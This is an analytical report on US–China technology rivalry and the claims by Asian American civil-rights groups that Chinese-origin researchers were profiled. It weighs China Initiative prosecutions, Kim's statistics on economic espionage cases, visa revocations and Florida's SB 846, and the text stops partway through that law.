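# Asian American Advocacy Groups on US–China Technology Rivalry and the Profiling of Chinese-Origin Researchers

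## The groups, their argument and the early spy cases

The United States and China compete for the lead in artificial intelligence, semiconductors and other technologies with both military and commercial uses. US officials accuse the Chinese government of stealing American research and trade secrets, and American courts have convicted people of helping it. Several civil rights organisations accept this, but argue that officials, universities and employers too often treat Chinese origin as a sign of risk when looking for those responsible. They call this profiling, which means using ancestry, ethnicity or national origin, instead of evidence of conduct, as a reason to suspect, investigate or exclude someone. Their main target was the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage and trade secret theft for China that ran from November 2018 to February 2022. The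 dispute began well before the programme and has continued since it ended.

### The five organisations

Four of the five groups are Asian American. The Committee of 100, founded in 1989, is made up of prominent Chinese Americans in business, government, universities and the arts. All its members are US citizens, as it stressed in an anniversary statement against profiling (Committee of 100, 2019). Its two missions are to promote the full participation of Chinese Americans in national life and constructive relations between the United States and Greater China. It works largely through studies and surveys. The best known is an analysis, made with the lawyer Andrew Chongseh Kim, of prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act (EEA). This 1996 law makes stealing trade secrets a federal crime, with heavier penalties when a foreign government benefits.

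Asian Americans Advancing Justice | AAJC, founded in 1991, speaks for Asian Americans of every background. It lobbies, testifies in Congress and organises joint letters with other groups. APA Justice is a smaller, volunteer platform that grew out of two failed prosecutions in 2015. It keeps scientists, lawyers and congressional offices informed through meetings and a newsletter. Professors founded the newest group, the Asian American Scholar Forum, in February 2021, while the China Initiative was running. The associations that co-sponsored its first webinars represented more than 5,000 Asian American academics, according to its *Statement for Congressional Roundtable* (2021). The forum also files briefs in support of accused scientists. Its executive director, Gisela Perez Kusakawa, previously founded the anti-profiling department at Advancing Justice, so agreement between the groups' statements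 should not count as independent corroboration.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), founded in 1920, is a general civil liberties organisation with no particular Asian American constituency. Its role is litigation, and its lawyers have represented two of the scientists discussed below.

The Committee of 100's second mission has led to accusations that it is too close to Beijing. The best-documented version is in a note to *The Chinese American Community*, a study of Chinese government influence by the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford. The note reports that unnamed Committee members described significant pressure from the Chinese consulate to follow the party line. According to the note, some prominent members openly sympathised with the party's goals, and one who held a senior position was also an "overseas director" of a friendship association in the party's "united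 front", the network it uses to cultivate supporters outside the party. The Hoover Institution also credits the Committee with debating whether to bar its leaders from such posts, and warns against placing Chinese Americans as a group under an "indiscriminate cloud of suspicion".

Right-leaning news outlets went further. In 2022 the Washington Free Beacon listed members' ties to Chinese state-linked companies and recalled that China's president, Xi Jinping, had praised the Committee as a "friendly group". Committee of 100 (2022) called the insinuations "patently untrue and corrosive" and said that it opposes any foreign power's efforts to influence American society. It had responded similarly to a Fox News story in 2021. Consular pressure proves that Beijing wants the Committee's support, but not that Beijing gets it. It is more serious for someone who helps lead a group with views on US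 policy towards China to hold a united front post. None of this changes a count of court records, which anyone can repeat, but it is a reason to check the Committee's research against work done elsewhere.

### The argument, link by link

The fullest recent statement of the groups' shared argument is *Testimony of John C. Yang* (2026), which Yang, the president of Advancing Justice, submitted to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in June. Yang opens by conceding that Chinese economic espionage is real and that Congress has a duty to address it. Committee of 100 makes the same concession in *On Foreign Influence, False Accusation, and the Obligation to Distinguish Between Them* (2026), where it calls the prosecution of a Los Angeles-area mayor who acted covertly for China legitimate and necessary. The groups object to how people come under suspicion in response to these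 threats.

The groups' argument starts with the language of officials, who, they say, describe the rivalry as a contest with a whole society. Yang cites the FBI's "whole-of-society" messaging and its warnings about "non-traditional collectors", people such as students and researchers who gather information without being professional spies. Establishing this step of the argument would require the officials' words and some sign that people lower in the system understood them as a warning about an ethnic group. The officials' words are mixed. According to the Beijing Bulletin's *Alarm bell for us*, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, called at the June hearing for a "whole-of-society" response to Chinese influence, while the hearing also presented the Communist Party as the "largest oppressor of Chinese people in the world", which is hardly hostile to Chinese Americans. The groups worry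 about how a field agent or a university administrator will act on such a broad warning.

Next, they argue, superiors press agencies to produce cases. Proof would consist of orders or targets, plus prosecutions that nobody would have brought without them. Investigators under that pressure, they say, then treat any "nexus to China" as a reason to investigate, whether it is a job, a grant, a relative or a co-author. Testing this requires comparing researchers who have undisclosed Chinese ties with researchers who have undisclosed ties to another country, and comparing people of Chinese ancestry with people of different ancestry who have the same Chinese ties. Without the second comparison, it is impossible to tell suspicion of links from suspicion of ancestry in the data. Some of the attention also has an innocent explanation, since the Hoover Institution documents how Beijing courts people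 of Chinese descent abroad and presumes that they owe it some loyalty. A link may be a reasonable place to start looking, but Yang objects to investigations based on nothing else.

Treating a link to China as grounds for suspicion makes ordinary academic conduct suspect. The Asian American Scholar Forum complained in 2021 that prosecutors were criminalising routine activities, including professors' letters of recommendation for their own students. It added that disclosure rules had been unclear and changing, and that the National Science Foundation itself had kept an office in Beijing to promote collaboration until February 2018. It is fairly clear what evidence matters in disclosure cases: the rule in force when the researcher filled in the form, what the researcher understood by it, and how the agency treated the same omission by others. The Forum acknowledged "reporting errors and falsehoods"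 but said that universities and funding agencies could deal with them through administrative sanctions.

The claim that people suffer even without a conviction is the easiest to establish, because employment files and court records can settle it. The last claim is the hardest to establish. The groups say that talented researchers leave or stay away, so the policy weakens the country it is meant to protect. Proving this requires showing that more researchers left than would have anyway, and then estimating what secrets enforcement kept safe, since a policy can do harm and still be worth it. The Forum's 2021 examples, a handful of unnamed scientists who had left or were thinking of leaving, are not enough evidence for this. Even if the last claim failed, the civil rights complaint would stand, because it is wrong to treat a citizen as a suspect over ancestry, whether or not scientists leave.

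### Three complaints under one word

The groups set this in a longer history. The Chinese Exclusion Act of 1882 was the first US immigration law to bar a specific ethnic group, and during the Second World War the government incarcerated about 120,000 Japanese Americans in the name of national security. *Open Letter from Committee of 100 President Zhengyu Huang* connects that past to the present through the "perpetual foreigner" stereotype, the assumption that Asian Americans are foreign and of doubtful loyalty, no matter how long they have been American. The parallel is limited because the exclusion law named the group it barred, whereas espionage and fraud laws apply to everyone. Anyone who alleges bias in the use of those laws therefore has to prove it.

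Advocates use "profiling" for at least three complaints, each requiring different proof. The first is intentional discrimination, in which an official acts against someone because of ancestry. American constitutional law requires evidence of purpose for this, and a defendant who alleges selective prosecution must normally show that prosecutors did not charge similar people of another race. The second is unequal effect, in which a programme affects one group more heavily than others, whatever anyone intended. Counts of defendants can reveal such an effect, but they cannot by themselves rule out that China's government recruits disproportionately among people of Chinese origin. The third is a climate of fear, or chilling effect, in which people give up lawful activities such as applying for a grant or working with a colleague abroad. Surveys can measure this effect, and the fear can be widespread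 even where the actual danger is small.

The groups do not consistently distinguish between these. Huang presents disparities in EEA prosecutions as "hard evidence" of a trend of racial profiling, inferring motive directly from effect. Yang titles one part of his testimony "National Security as a Pretext for Exclusion", but concedes a page later that enforcement initiatives may have been "well-intentioned at their outset". That concession is hard to reconcile with the title, because a pretext implies a hidden motive.

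An academic version of the argument has a similar gap. Zhao (2026), in *The Costs of U.S.-China Militarized Rivalry for Chinese and Asian Americans*, contends that the rivalry itself has fed discrimination. In a 2024 survey that he cites, by the Committee of 100 and the research organisation NORC, 65 per cent of Chinese American respondents said that relations between the two countries harmed the way other Americans treated them. In a 2025 poll by the Asian American Foundation, 40 per cent of Americans thought Asian Americans more loyal to their countries of origin than to the United States, double the share in 2021. These are striking numbers about perception and public opinion, and they make biased decisions more plausible. They do not observe an investigator making one. (A Committee of 100 staff member reviewed Zhao's paper before publication.)

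Legal protection also depends on immigration status. US citizens, whether by birth or naturalisation, have full constitutional protection against official discrimination by race or ancestry, and need no visa that an official could revoke. Permanent residents have much of the same protection but can face deportation on certain grounds. Visa holders, including most Chinese graduate students, have the right to a fair trial if charged with a crime. However, the federal government may sort people by nationality when deciding who may enter and stay, and judges seldom intervene. A court may therefore uphold a rule against Chinese nationals, but would almost certainly strike down the same rule against Americans of Chinese descent.

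### Lee, Chen and Xi

The movement grew out of three prosecutions of naturalised US citizens, all before the China Initiative. Recent rivalry alone does not easily explain these cases, since the first began in 1999 and Zhao places the shift from cooperation to competition in the years after the 2008 financial crisis.

Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, was suspected of giving China secrets about American warheads. In December 1999 prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling classified data, but none of espionage. He then spent nine months in solitary confinement. In September 2000 the government dropped 58 counts, and Lee pleaded guilty to one of unlawfully retaining national defence information. Judge James Parker apologised to him in court and rebuked the government. In 2006 Lee received about $1.6 million from the government and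 five news organisations to settle a privacy suit over leaks about him. Yang recounts the confinement, the apology and the payment but omits the plea, which matters because Lee had copied restricted weapons data onto portable tapes. Even so, his treatment was far harsher than was justified by what the government could prove.

Sherry Chen, who was born in China and has been a US citizen since 1997, built a flood forecasting model for the Ohio River at the National Weather Service. She sent a former classmate in China some publicly available information and referred him to a colleague for more. The colleague reported her. According to the ACLU's *Sherry Chen v. United States*, an internal security unit of the Commerce Department, the Weather Service's parent, began investigating her in 2012. Agents arrested her in front of her co-workers in 2014. Prosecutors accused her of unlawfully downloading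 data from a restricted government database and of making false statements. She had opened the database with a password that her whole office shared. She had also told investigators that she thought she last saw the classmate in 2011, but they had met in 2012. She faced up to 25 years in prison. In March 2015, just before her trial, the Justice Department dropped all the charges.

The Commerce Department fired her anyway. In 2018 an administrative judge found the dismissal unlawful and called Chen the victim of a "gross injustice", but the department appealed and put her on indefinite leave. Yang's 2026 testimony ends its account there, with the department still planning to remove her. Chen settled on 10 November 2022, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *U.S. Government to Pay $1.8 Million in Damages* (2022), which announced the settlement the next day. The ACLU's summary dates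 it to December. The Commerce Department agreed to pay $550,000, and the government added an annuity valued at $1.25 million over ten years. Chen also secured a letter acknowledging her work and a meeting with a senior official. By then the department had disbanded the security unit, after a Senate report described it as a "rogue, unaccountable police force". The ACLU places the investigation within a broad pattern of discrimination against Chinese Americans, but because Chen settled, no court had to decide that question.

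Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University in Philadelphia and a U.S. citizen since 2004, learned of the case against him when armed FBI agents entered his home early one morning in May 2015 and, by his account, pointed guns at his wife and two daughters. He was charged with four counts of wire fraud, which carried a maximum of 80 years in prison. The ACLU's *Xi v. United States* explains that prosecutors relied on emails in which Xi had supposedly told colleagues in China about a "pocket heater", a superconductor device he had promised its owner not to share. The emails were about a different superconductor technology that had been public for years. Prosecutors dropped the charges in September 2015. By then Temple had put him on leave and suspended him as interim department chair, and he had lost access to his laboratory and graduate students and run up large legal bills.

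The ACLU sees a pattern in three espionage-related cases against Chinese American scientists that prosecutors abandoned before trial within ten months: Xi's, Chen's, and one against two biologists at the drug company Eli Lilly. Three such failures in a row suggest that investigators suspected spying too readily and waited too long to consult anyone who understood the science. To tell whether the cause was bias or poor work, one would also need to know how often cases against other scientists collapsed in the same way.

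Xi sued in 2017, alleging that the lead FBI agent had knowingly or recklessly made false statements, that the government had searched his communications without a warrant, and that agents had singled him out for his ethnicity. His wife and elder daughter joined the suit, and the ACLU became co-counsel that October. A district judge dismissed nine of the ten claims in April 2021. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Xi v. Haugen*, the Third Circuit ruled on the appeal in May 2023, refusing to let the family seek damages from the agent personally but reviving their claims against the United States. The judges reasoned that the government's immunity for its officials' discretionary decisions does not cover unconstitutional acts, and that Xi had plausibly alleged violations of the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches and seizures. They found the discrimination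 claim too conclusory to proceed. The family can thus pursue the government over a baseless arrest, but the claim that matters most to the movement, that Xi was arrested because of his ancestry, has not yet survived the pleading stage. The trial court set new deadlines in April 2026, and as of 1 June the Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing, with no relief granted.

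## The China Initiative: prosecutions, statistics and the attempt to revive it

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative on 1 November 2018. According to the Department of Justice's fact sheet, John Demers, head of its National Security Division, led the programme with a senior FBI executive, five US Attorneys (the chief federal prosecutors of their districts) and other officials. Their first goal was to identify the most important trade secret cases and give investigators the means to finish them. The department unsealed charges the same day accusing a Taiwanese chipmaker, UMC, and a Chinese state-owned company of stealing secrets from Micron, an American semiconductor firm. UMC later pleaded guilty.

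In *Criminalizing China* (2020), the law professor Margaret Lewis could find no earlier Justice Department initiative named after a country. She considers there to be overwhelming evidence of theft by people connected to the Chinese state, and she does not accuse prosecutors of deliberately choosing defendants by ethnicity. She objects that a programme against "China" attaches suspicion to anyone with a link to the country, even though criminal law judges people as individuals.

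### From trade secrets to grant forms

In an April 2020 interview that Lewis quotes, Demers said he wanted all 94 US Attorneys' offices to bring cases under the programme. He said one a year would be great and two very impressive, but added, "If you do none, that's understandable and you'll get there next year." The Asian American Scholar Forum's *The China Initiative* (2024) cites his wish as evidence that officials suspected people because of their race instead of their conduct. His request fell short of a quota, since he excused offices that had nothing to bring, but he made it fairly clear that he expected cases from them the following year.

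Carol Lam, a former US Attorney in San Diego, argues in a commentary published with Kim's *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (2021) that initiatives can lead prosecutors to bring weak cases. Prosecutors normally choose the strongest of many possible cases. Under an initiative, she says, headquarters first announces the outcome it wants, then judges agents and prosecutors, formally or informally, on whether they deliver it. After the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, task forces set up to pursue large bank frauds found them hard to prove and used small thefts by bank tellers to raise their case counts. Lam did not work on the China Initiative, so her account gives a reason to expect weak cases but does not show that the initiative produced them.

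Researchers became frequent targets in 2019. The year before, the National Institutes of Health had warned more than 10,000 institutions about foreign infiltration of research, according to *'Overheated'*, an investigation for the legal news service Law360 (Queen, 2021). By September 2021 prosecutors had indicted 23 academics under the programme, only two of them for economic espionage. Most of the others faced charges over paperwork or false statements. Many of these were research integrity cases, in which prosecutors charged academics with failing to disclose foreign jobs, grants or affiliations, but not with spying or theft.

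Two counts of the whole programme found charges under the Economic Espionage Act (EEA) in about a quarter of cases. Jeremy Wu of APA Justice reviewed the Department of Justice's public list in August 2021 and found EEA charges in 17 of 71 cases, but in only 3 of the 31 added since July 2020. MIT Technology Review compiled its own database later that year and counted 77 cases, 19 of them with EEA charges. Neither count is exact, because the department never had a stable list. Wu noticed that it had removed a Cleveland Clinic researcher after dropping his case. The department said in written answers that its press office updated the page "periodically" and had revised it substantially in November 2021.

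The department also brought charges over answers on visa forms. In July 2021 it dropped its cases against five visiting Chinese scientists whom it had accused of hiding military service. Two had spent more than a year in jail. Queen obtained internal FBI reports in which analysts called the visa question an "unreliable indicator" of deception and judged that the cases had probably had minimal effect on technology transfer. Defence lawyers blamed pressure from the top. But agents arrested researchers from one defendant's university even though one of the reports had "strongly advised" field offices not to, so at least some of the push for arrests was local.

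Other cases ended in convictions. Song Guo Zheng, a rheumatologist at Ohio State University, pleaded guilty to a false statement on a grant application and received more than three years in prison. A jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who, according to prosecutors, had concealed a contract worth $50,000 a month under the Thousand Talents Plan, a Chinese state recruitment scheme. *DOJ’s China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the guilty verdicts as a mixture of clear economic espionage and apparently minor administrative infractions. The Scientist's *Department of Justice Ends Controversial China Initiative* reports that a judge threw out three of the four convictions of Franklin Tao, a chemical engineer at the University of Kansas, in September 2022. An appeals court overturned the last in 2024.

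### Gang Chen and Anming Hu

In January 2021, prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology professor and naturalised US citizen, with fraud and false statements for allegedly not disclosing positions and other connections in China, including on a 2017 application for an Energy Department grant. They also accused him of failing to report a foreign bank account. None of the charges alleged theft. Andrew Lelling, the US Attorney in Boston, said the problem was lying about the collaboration, not the collaboration itself. But he also said the allegations implied a case "not just about greed, but about loyalty to China".

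The grant charge depended on what the Energy Department had required applicants to disclose. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), Chen argues that prosecutors failed to obtain and hand over evidence that the department had never expected him to list the activities in question. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 2022. The law firm Dechert's *Department of Justice “China Initiative” Dead in Name, Alive in Substance* notes that they admitted they could no longer meet their burden of proof. Chen later told a student journalist about the shock to his wife and children, in AAJA Voices' *It won’t take long until it’s my turn*.

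The case's failure shows that prosecutors charged him before establishing what the form required, but not why they did so. Lelling's remark about loyalty is more troubling, because disloyalty is not an element of fraud or false statements, and the remark fits the stereotype of Asian Americans as perpetual foreigners.

The case against Anming Hu began with a suspicion of spying. Hu, a Canadian citizen born in China, was an expert in welding technology at the University of Tennessee. According to another commentary on Kim's study, by the ACLU lawyers Ashley Gorski and Patrick Toomey, an FBI agent interviewed Hu after receiving a tip that he belonged to the Thousand Talents Plan. (Queen traces the suspicion to the agent's own Google search.) Hu described his ties to the Beijing University of Technology, which he had repeatedly disclosed to his employer. The agent asked him to spy for the FBI,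 and he declined. Agents then watched Hu and his son, a first-year student, for 21 months without finding evidence of espionage.

In February 2020 prosecutors charged Hu with three counts of wire fraud and three of making false statements. They said he had deceived NASA by hiding his Beijing post. NASA may not fund work with Chinese government institutions. At the trial in June 2021 the agent admitted that he had falsely accused Hu of spying, used false information to put him on the no-fly list, and wrongly told university administrators that he had links to the Chinese military. The university had dismissed Hu. The jury could not agree, and the department sought a second trial. On 9 September the judge acquitted Hu on all counts, ruling that no rational jury could convict him.

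Hu's case better supports the groups' claim about the "nexus to China", because a supposed link triggered the investigation and agents continued it after finding no evidence of spying. It is harder to say whether his ancestry also mattered. Lieber, who is not of Chinese origin, also had Chinese ties and went to trial, so Chinese ancestry was not a precondition for prosecution. But Lieber hid large payments, while Hu's university knew about his post.

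### What Kim counted

The most cited statistics come from Kim's study with the Committee of 100. He found 190 EEA cases, with 276 defendants, in federal court records from 1996 to 2020. Court files do not record race, so he and his assistants inferred it from names, using web searches for ambiguous ones such as Lee. They classed 137 names as Western (including Hispanic and Eastern European ones), 104 as Chinese, 25 as other Asian and 10 as Arabic or unclear. They assumed that defendants were US citizens unless an indictment or press release identified them as foreign, as was the case for about half of those with Chinese names.

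People of Chinese descent made up 16 per cent of defendants from 1996 to 2008 and a majority from 2009. Kim counts a defendant as possibly innocent or falsely accused if a jury acquitted him, if prosecutors dropped every charge, or if he was convicted only of a false statement or similar "process" offence arising from the investigation. He excludes pending cases, including those of 17 people charged while abroad.

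| Kim's findings, 1996–2020 | Western names | Chinese names | All Asian names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summons instead of arrest | 62% | 22% | 31% |
| Denied bail | 1.6% | 8.2% | 7.5% |
| Possibly falsely accused | 11% | 25% | 26% |
| Average sentence | 12 months | 27 months | 23 months |
| Press release on the charges | 51% | 83% | 80% |

Kim classed one in three of the Asian defendants he took to be US citizens as possibly falsely accused. He concedes that people in this category may be guilty, since prosecutors also drop cases when they lose key evidence. But he omits this caveat in his summary, writing that defendants with Asian names were "more than twice as likely to be falsely ...".

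Kim could not control for the value of what each defendant stole, so the longer sentences in the table may partly reflect bigger thefts. The department may have publicised cases involving a foreign government because they were more newsworthy. The bail figures are probably based on only about ten people who stayed in custody.

Kim's *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (2018) had found much the same in a random sample of 187 defendants in 136 cases from 1997 to 2015. The Chinese share of defendants rose from 17 to 52 per cent after 2009. Prosecutors never proved a serious crime against 22 per cent of Asian defendants, compared with 11 per cent of those with Western names, and average sentences were 22 months for the first group and 11 for the second. The agreement between the two studies suggests the coding is reliable, but the later study is not an independent replication because it covers the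 same years and adds five more. MIT Technology Review's 77 cases do not provide a check on the disparity in outcomes either, because they come from a single programme and mostly involve other offences. Kim's later study covers a single law over 25 years and does not include Hu or Gang Chen, who were not charged under it.

Guo (2021) wrote in *US unfairly targeting Chinese over industrial spying, says report* that Kim's numbers "directly contradict" the department's messaging. The department claimed on the programme's web page, archived by the USC US-China Institute, that about 80 per cent of economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct benefiting the Chinese state. In Kim's data, 46 per cent of defendants allegedly stole for China. The two figures are compatible because the EEA creates two offences. The department's figure covers only economic espionage, which requires a foreign beneficiary.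 Kim's also covers ordinary theft of trade secrets, such as an engineer taking files to an American competitor.

The timing is a more serious problem, because the Chinese share jumped around 2009, nine years before the programme began. The best-known statistic in the campaign against the China Initiative therefore mostly describes earlier prosecutions. Lewis, commenting on the study, also points out that defendants with Chinese and Western names escaped conviction at similar rates in the study's latest period, because more cases against those with Western names were failing.

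### What the count can prove

Recruitment patterns could also explain Kim's figures on who faced charges. If Beijing's recruiters approach mainly people of Chinese descent, more of the guilty will be of Chinese descent. John Hemann, who prosecuted early China Initiative cases, told Queen there is evidence that Beijing cultivates sources in American research institutions. The Hoover Institution describes groups in the United States that pass on technology and are managed by specialists linked to the Chinese government. Tromblay (2025), in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, calls insiders the most damaging channel and warns that new "foreign expert" schemes now work alongside Thousand Talents.

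The share of defendants who are of Chinese origin cannot by itself show whether investigators watch people of Chinese origin more closely. Suppose that 1,000 people steal trade secrets and prosecutors charge 100 of them, 60 of Chinese origin. This could happen if 600 of the thieves were of Chinese origin, perhaps because of Beijing's recruiting, and investigators caught 10 per cent of every group. It could also happen if only 300 were, but investigators watched them more closely and caught 20 per cent of them, against about 6 per cent of the other 700. Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly told Guo that nobody knows how many people commit economic espionage, only how many get caught.

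The rate of failed cases is more informative than the number of Chinese-origin defendants, because recruitment might explain the number but not why the cases against them fail more often. Mike German, a former FBI agent, told Guo that the difference in failure rates was "strong evidence" of prosecutors charging on weaker evidence.

Even so, prosecutors could produce Kim's 11 and 25 per cent while applying the same standard to everyone. In a hypothetical example, they charge anyone they have at least a 70 per cent chance of convicting, and cases are either strong (95 per cent end in conviction) or borderline (70 per cent do). If 76 of 100 defendants with Western names face strong cases and 24 face borderline ones, about 11 are not convicted. If 20 of 100 defendants with Chinese names face strong cases and 80 face borderline ones, 25 are not convicted. Defendants with Chinese names might face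 more borderline cases because witnesses and documents are in China. Economists who study police searches call this the problem of inframarginality, meaning that we cannot tell from an average failure rate how weak a case had to be before officials dropped it.

The example works only if the quality of evidence differs hugely, so a lower threshold for charging Chinese-origin suspects remains the likelier explanation. That lower threshold need not come from prejudice. Kim suggested in 2018 that prosecutors may charge early because they fear a suspect will flee to a country without an extradition treaty. His later data suggest this fear is exaggerated, since only one of 249 defendants released on bail fled, a Chinese citizen. To distinguish caution from bias, researchers would need the department's internal charging memos and records of the cases it declined, which it does not publish.

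### The end of the programme and the attempt to revive it

After the failures of 2021, officials began to supervise local cases more closely and planned to review all current ones, BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported that October. Matthew Olsen, who took over the National Security Division that autumn, ended the programme on 23 February 2022. In his speech *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) said he believed that "genuine national security concerns" had driven the department's actions. But he said that grouping cases under the China Initiative name had helped create a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to conduct related to China, or viewed people with ethnic or family ties there differently.

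Olsen conceded that there was a perception of bias but did not concede actual bias, though the groups often cite his speech as a vindication. His review did not clear the department either, because he described it as "forward-looking", focused on whether the framework still served the department, and published no audit of past charging decisions. AIP noted that he did not address allegations that some cases were ill-founded or had violated defendants' rights.

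Olsen did change the rules for research integrity cases. His division would supervise them and weigh the evidence of intent, the importance of any omission, and any connection to national or economic security before choosing between criminal charges and civil or administrative remedies. Voluntarily correcting a disclosure would count in a researcher's favour. These changes addressed the faults in the Gang Chen case fairly directly. He kept espionage by China's government as a priority within a broader strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea.

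Republicans objected to the decision. Representative Michael McCaul told The Washington Times (2022) that it would send US Attorneys "a very bad message", and compared 130 indictments under the previous administration with eight under President Biden's. The numbers alone don't show whether the fall reflected neglect, as he thought, or higher standards.

In July 2024 the House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that directed the department to re-establish the programme, but the Senate's version had no such provision. The House tried again in July 2025, using language in the report accompanying the bill for fiscal year 2026. Such reports lack the force of a statute, but agencies usually follow them because the same committee controls their money. A coalition of 82 organisations wrote to Congress in opposition, and more than 1,000 faculty members signed a separate letter. In January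 2026 negotiators removed the language from the final package. The letters showed that reviving the programme would meet political opposition, but it is unclear how much they contributed to the removal, since the Senate had already left the provision out of its bill in 2024.

### "China Initiative 2.0"

The argument about the practice continued after the vote on the name. At an Asian American Scholar Forum panel on 23 June 2026, Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor now in private practice, said that "we are clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". *‘China Initiative 2.0’* (Seth, 2026), in the South China Morning Post, reported that Fisher described a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China. Agents had searched some clients' homes and stopped others at the border. Most of the investigations had not led to charges.

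Clay Zhu, a California lawyer, told the same panel that the authorities had moved from criminal prosecution to civil enforcement, which attracts less attention (Samson, 2026, *Trump's crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*). If he is right, counts of indictments like those by Kim and MIT Technology Review would miss most of the enforcement.

Prosecutors have still won criminal cases. They accused Youhuang Xiang, a Chinese research scholar at Indiana University, of smuggling E. coli samples sent to him from China, hidden in a shipment of clothing, and of concealing his membership of the Chinese Communist Party. Agents arrested him at Chicago's O'Hare airport in November 2025. He spent four months in custody, pleaded guilty in April 2026 and was deported. The smuggling charge makes his case unlike Gang Chen's, but the allegation about party membership resembles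 the failed visa cases of 2020. Because Xiang pleaded guilty after months in custody, the evidence against him was tested less than it would have been at trial.

Fisher and Zhu know about cases from their own clients, who are not a random sample, and neither gave a total. The FBI's director did give totals, but for different categories. In February 2020 he spoke of about 1,000 investigations into attempted technology theft linked to China, and by June of more than 2,000 that led back to the Chinese government. Neither figure shows how many suspects were researchers, citizens or innocent. As Lam explains, agents can open an investigation with very little justification, and if they close it without charges, there is no court record.

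People under investigation also have reasons to keep quiet. Daniel Olmos, a Silicon Valley defence lawyer, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021) that he had advised as many as ten Chinese-born professors and research fellows, and that almost all had lost their jobs or come under pressure to leave. Randy Katz, a former vice chancellor for research at Berkeley, recalls in Kim's report that a federal agency became suspicious of a Chinese American professor over the number of papers the professor had written with colleagues in China. Katz investigated and concluded that the work was open and separate from the professor's American grants. The agency was not convinced, and the professor agreed not to apply for funding for a time. No prosecutor was involved, so none of the counts include the case.

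## Visa revocations, state hiring laws and the loss of researchers

Rules on visas, hiring and grants can keep researchers out of laboratories without an accusation or prosecution, because they restrict people by nationality, residence or field of study. They are in one respect easier to judge than prosecutions, because anyone can read whom they cover without having to infer a pattern from defendants' names. They can be worse for the people affected, who, unlike defendants, have no charge to contest.

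### Rubio's announcement

On 28 May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, particularly those with connections to the Chinese Communist Party and those in "critical fields". He also promised closer scrutiny of all future visa applications from China and Hong Kong. GBH's *Rubio says U.S. will aggressively revoke visas for many Chinese students* (2025) reported that about 280,000 Chinese students were in the country, from high school to graduate level. Rubio did not define the categories he mentioned, so it was unclear how many of these students were at risk. GBH guessed that by "critical fields" he meant fields such as semiconductor engineering and aerospace.

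The State Department defended the revocations on security grounds. Its spokesperson Tammy Bruce said that keeping out people who "might pose a threat" was key to protecting Americans at home, according to Axios' *U.S. to begin revoking visas for Chinese students* (2025). Homeland Security had been more specific a week earlier, in a letter barring international students at Harvard. Fortune (2025) reported that Secretary Kristi Noem accused the university of training members of a Chinese paramilitary group, the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, and of "coordinating with the Chinese Communist Party". The training allegation concerns specific conduct with a named organisation. To support the coordination allegation, Noem cited research collaborations with Chinese scholars, which is much closer to the groups' complaint about the "nexus to China".

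The Asian American Scholar Forum (2025) objected the next day that the policy targeted students "based on national origin and field of study". Its director, Kusakawa, called this "blanket suspicion" that would dismantle a pipeline of talent. Representative Judy Chu, the first Chinese American woman elected to Congress, condemned the policy in similar terms the same day (Office of Rep. Judy Chu, *Rep. Judy Chu Condemns Secretary of State Marco Rubio's Announcement*, 2025).

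It is unclear how far officials carried out Rubio's threat. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOS announces visa revocations for Chinese students* lists it as a final agency directive, effective the day it was announced, but gives no current status. President Trump undercut the threat that August by saying the United States would let in 600,000 Chinese students, about twice the number then in the country.

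### When a nationality rule is profiling

A visa rule for Chinese nationals is based on citizenship rather than ancestry, so it does not apply to a Canadian citizen born in Shanghai who has no Chinese passport. Governments routinely sort visa applicants by nationality, and there is a serious argument for doing so here, because Beijing can pressure its citizens through their families or scholarships, whatever their loyalties. That justifies asking Chinese applicants more questions than Canadian ones.

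Using nationality in place of information about the person is harder to justify. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Report and Recommendation on the Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), in a case about a Florida hiring law, describes how much of this information the government already collects. Consular officers interview student visa applicants, take their fingerprints and check them against law enforcement and terrorism databases. Federal law also excludes anyone coming to spy or to export restricted technology illegally. Party membership is a separate ground for exclusion, but the provision, as the court quotes it, applies to immigrants, not to students on temporary visas.

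Under Rubio's policy, officials give new visa applications extra scrutiny but still decide each case individually. They are not judging the individual if, without new evidence, they revoke the visa of an enrolled student they have already vetted. A student's field helps show what she could take home, but not whether she would. "Connections" to the party could mean holding a post in it or merely having a parent who is a member. Because Rubio presented party ties and critical fields only as examples, officials could in principle revoke a visa on nationality alone. That would be profiling as the groups define it, even though American courts might well allow it.

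### Florida's SB 846

States have much less freedom to act on nationality. Florida tested the limits in May 2023 with a package of laws. WUSF (2025) reports that Governor Ron DeSantis described the package as part of a "commitment to crack down on Communist China". One of the laws, SB 846 (Florida Senate, *International cultural agreements*, 2023), restricts the foreign ties of public universities and colleges and names seven countries of concern: China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro.

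A public university needs a state board's approval to enter a partnership or agreement with a "foreign principal." The term includes anyone whose domicile, or permanent home, is in one of the seven countries and who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. The law defines an agreement as a written declaration that both sides want to work together on academic matters or research. Although this definition does not obviously cover jobs, universities applied it to graduate assistantships and postdoctoral posts, and the ACLU of Florida's *Yin v. Diaz Complaint* (2024) treats it as covering all academic employment.

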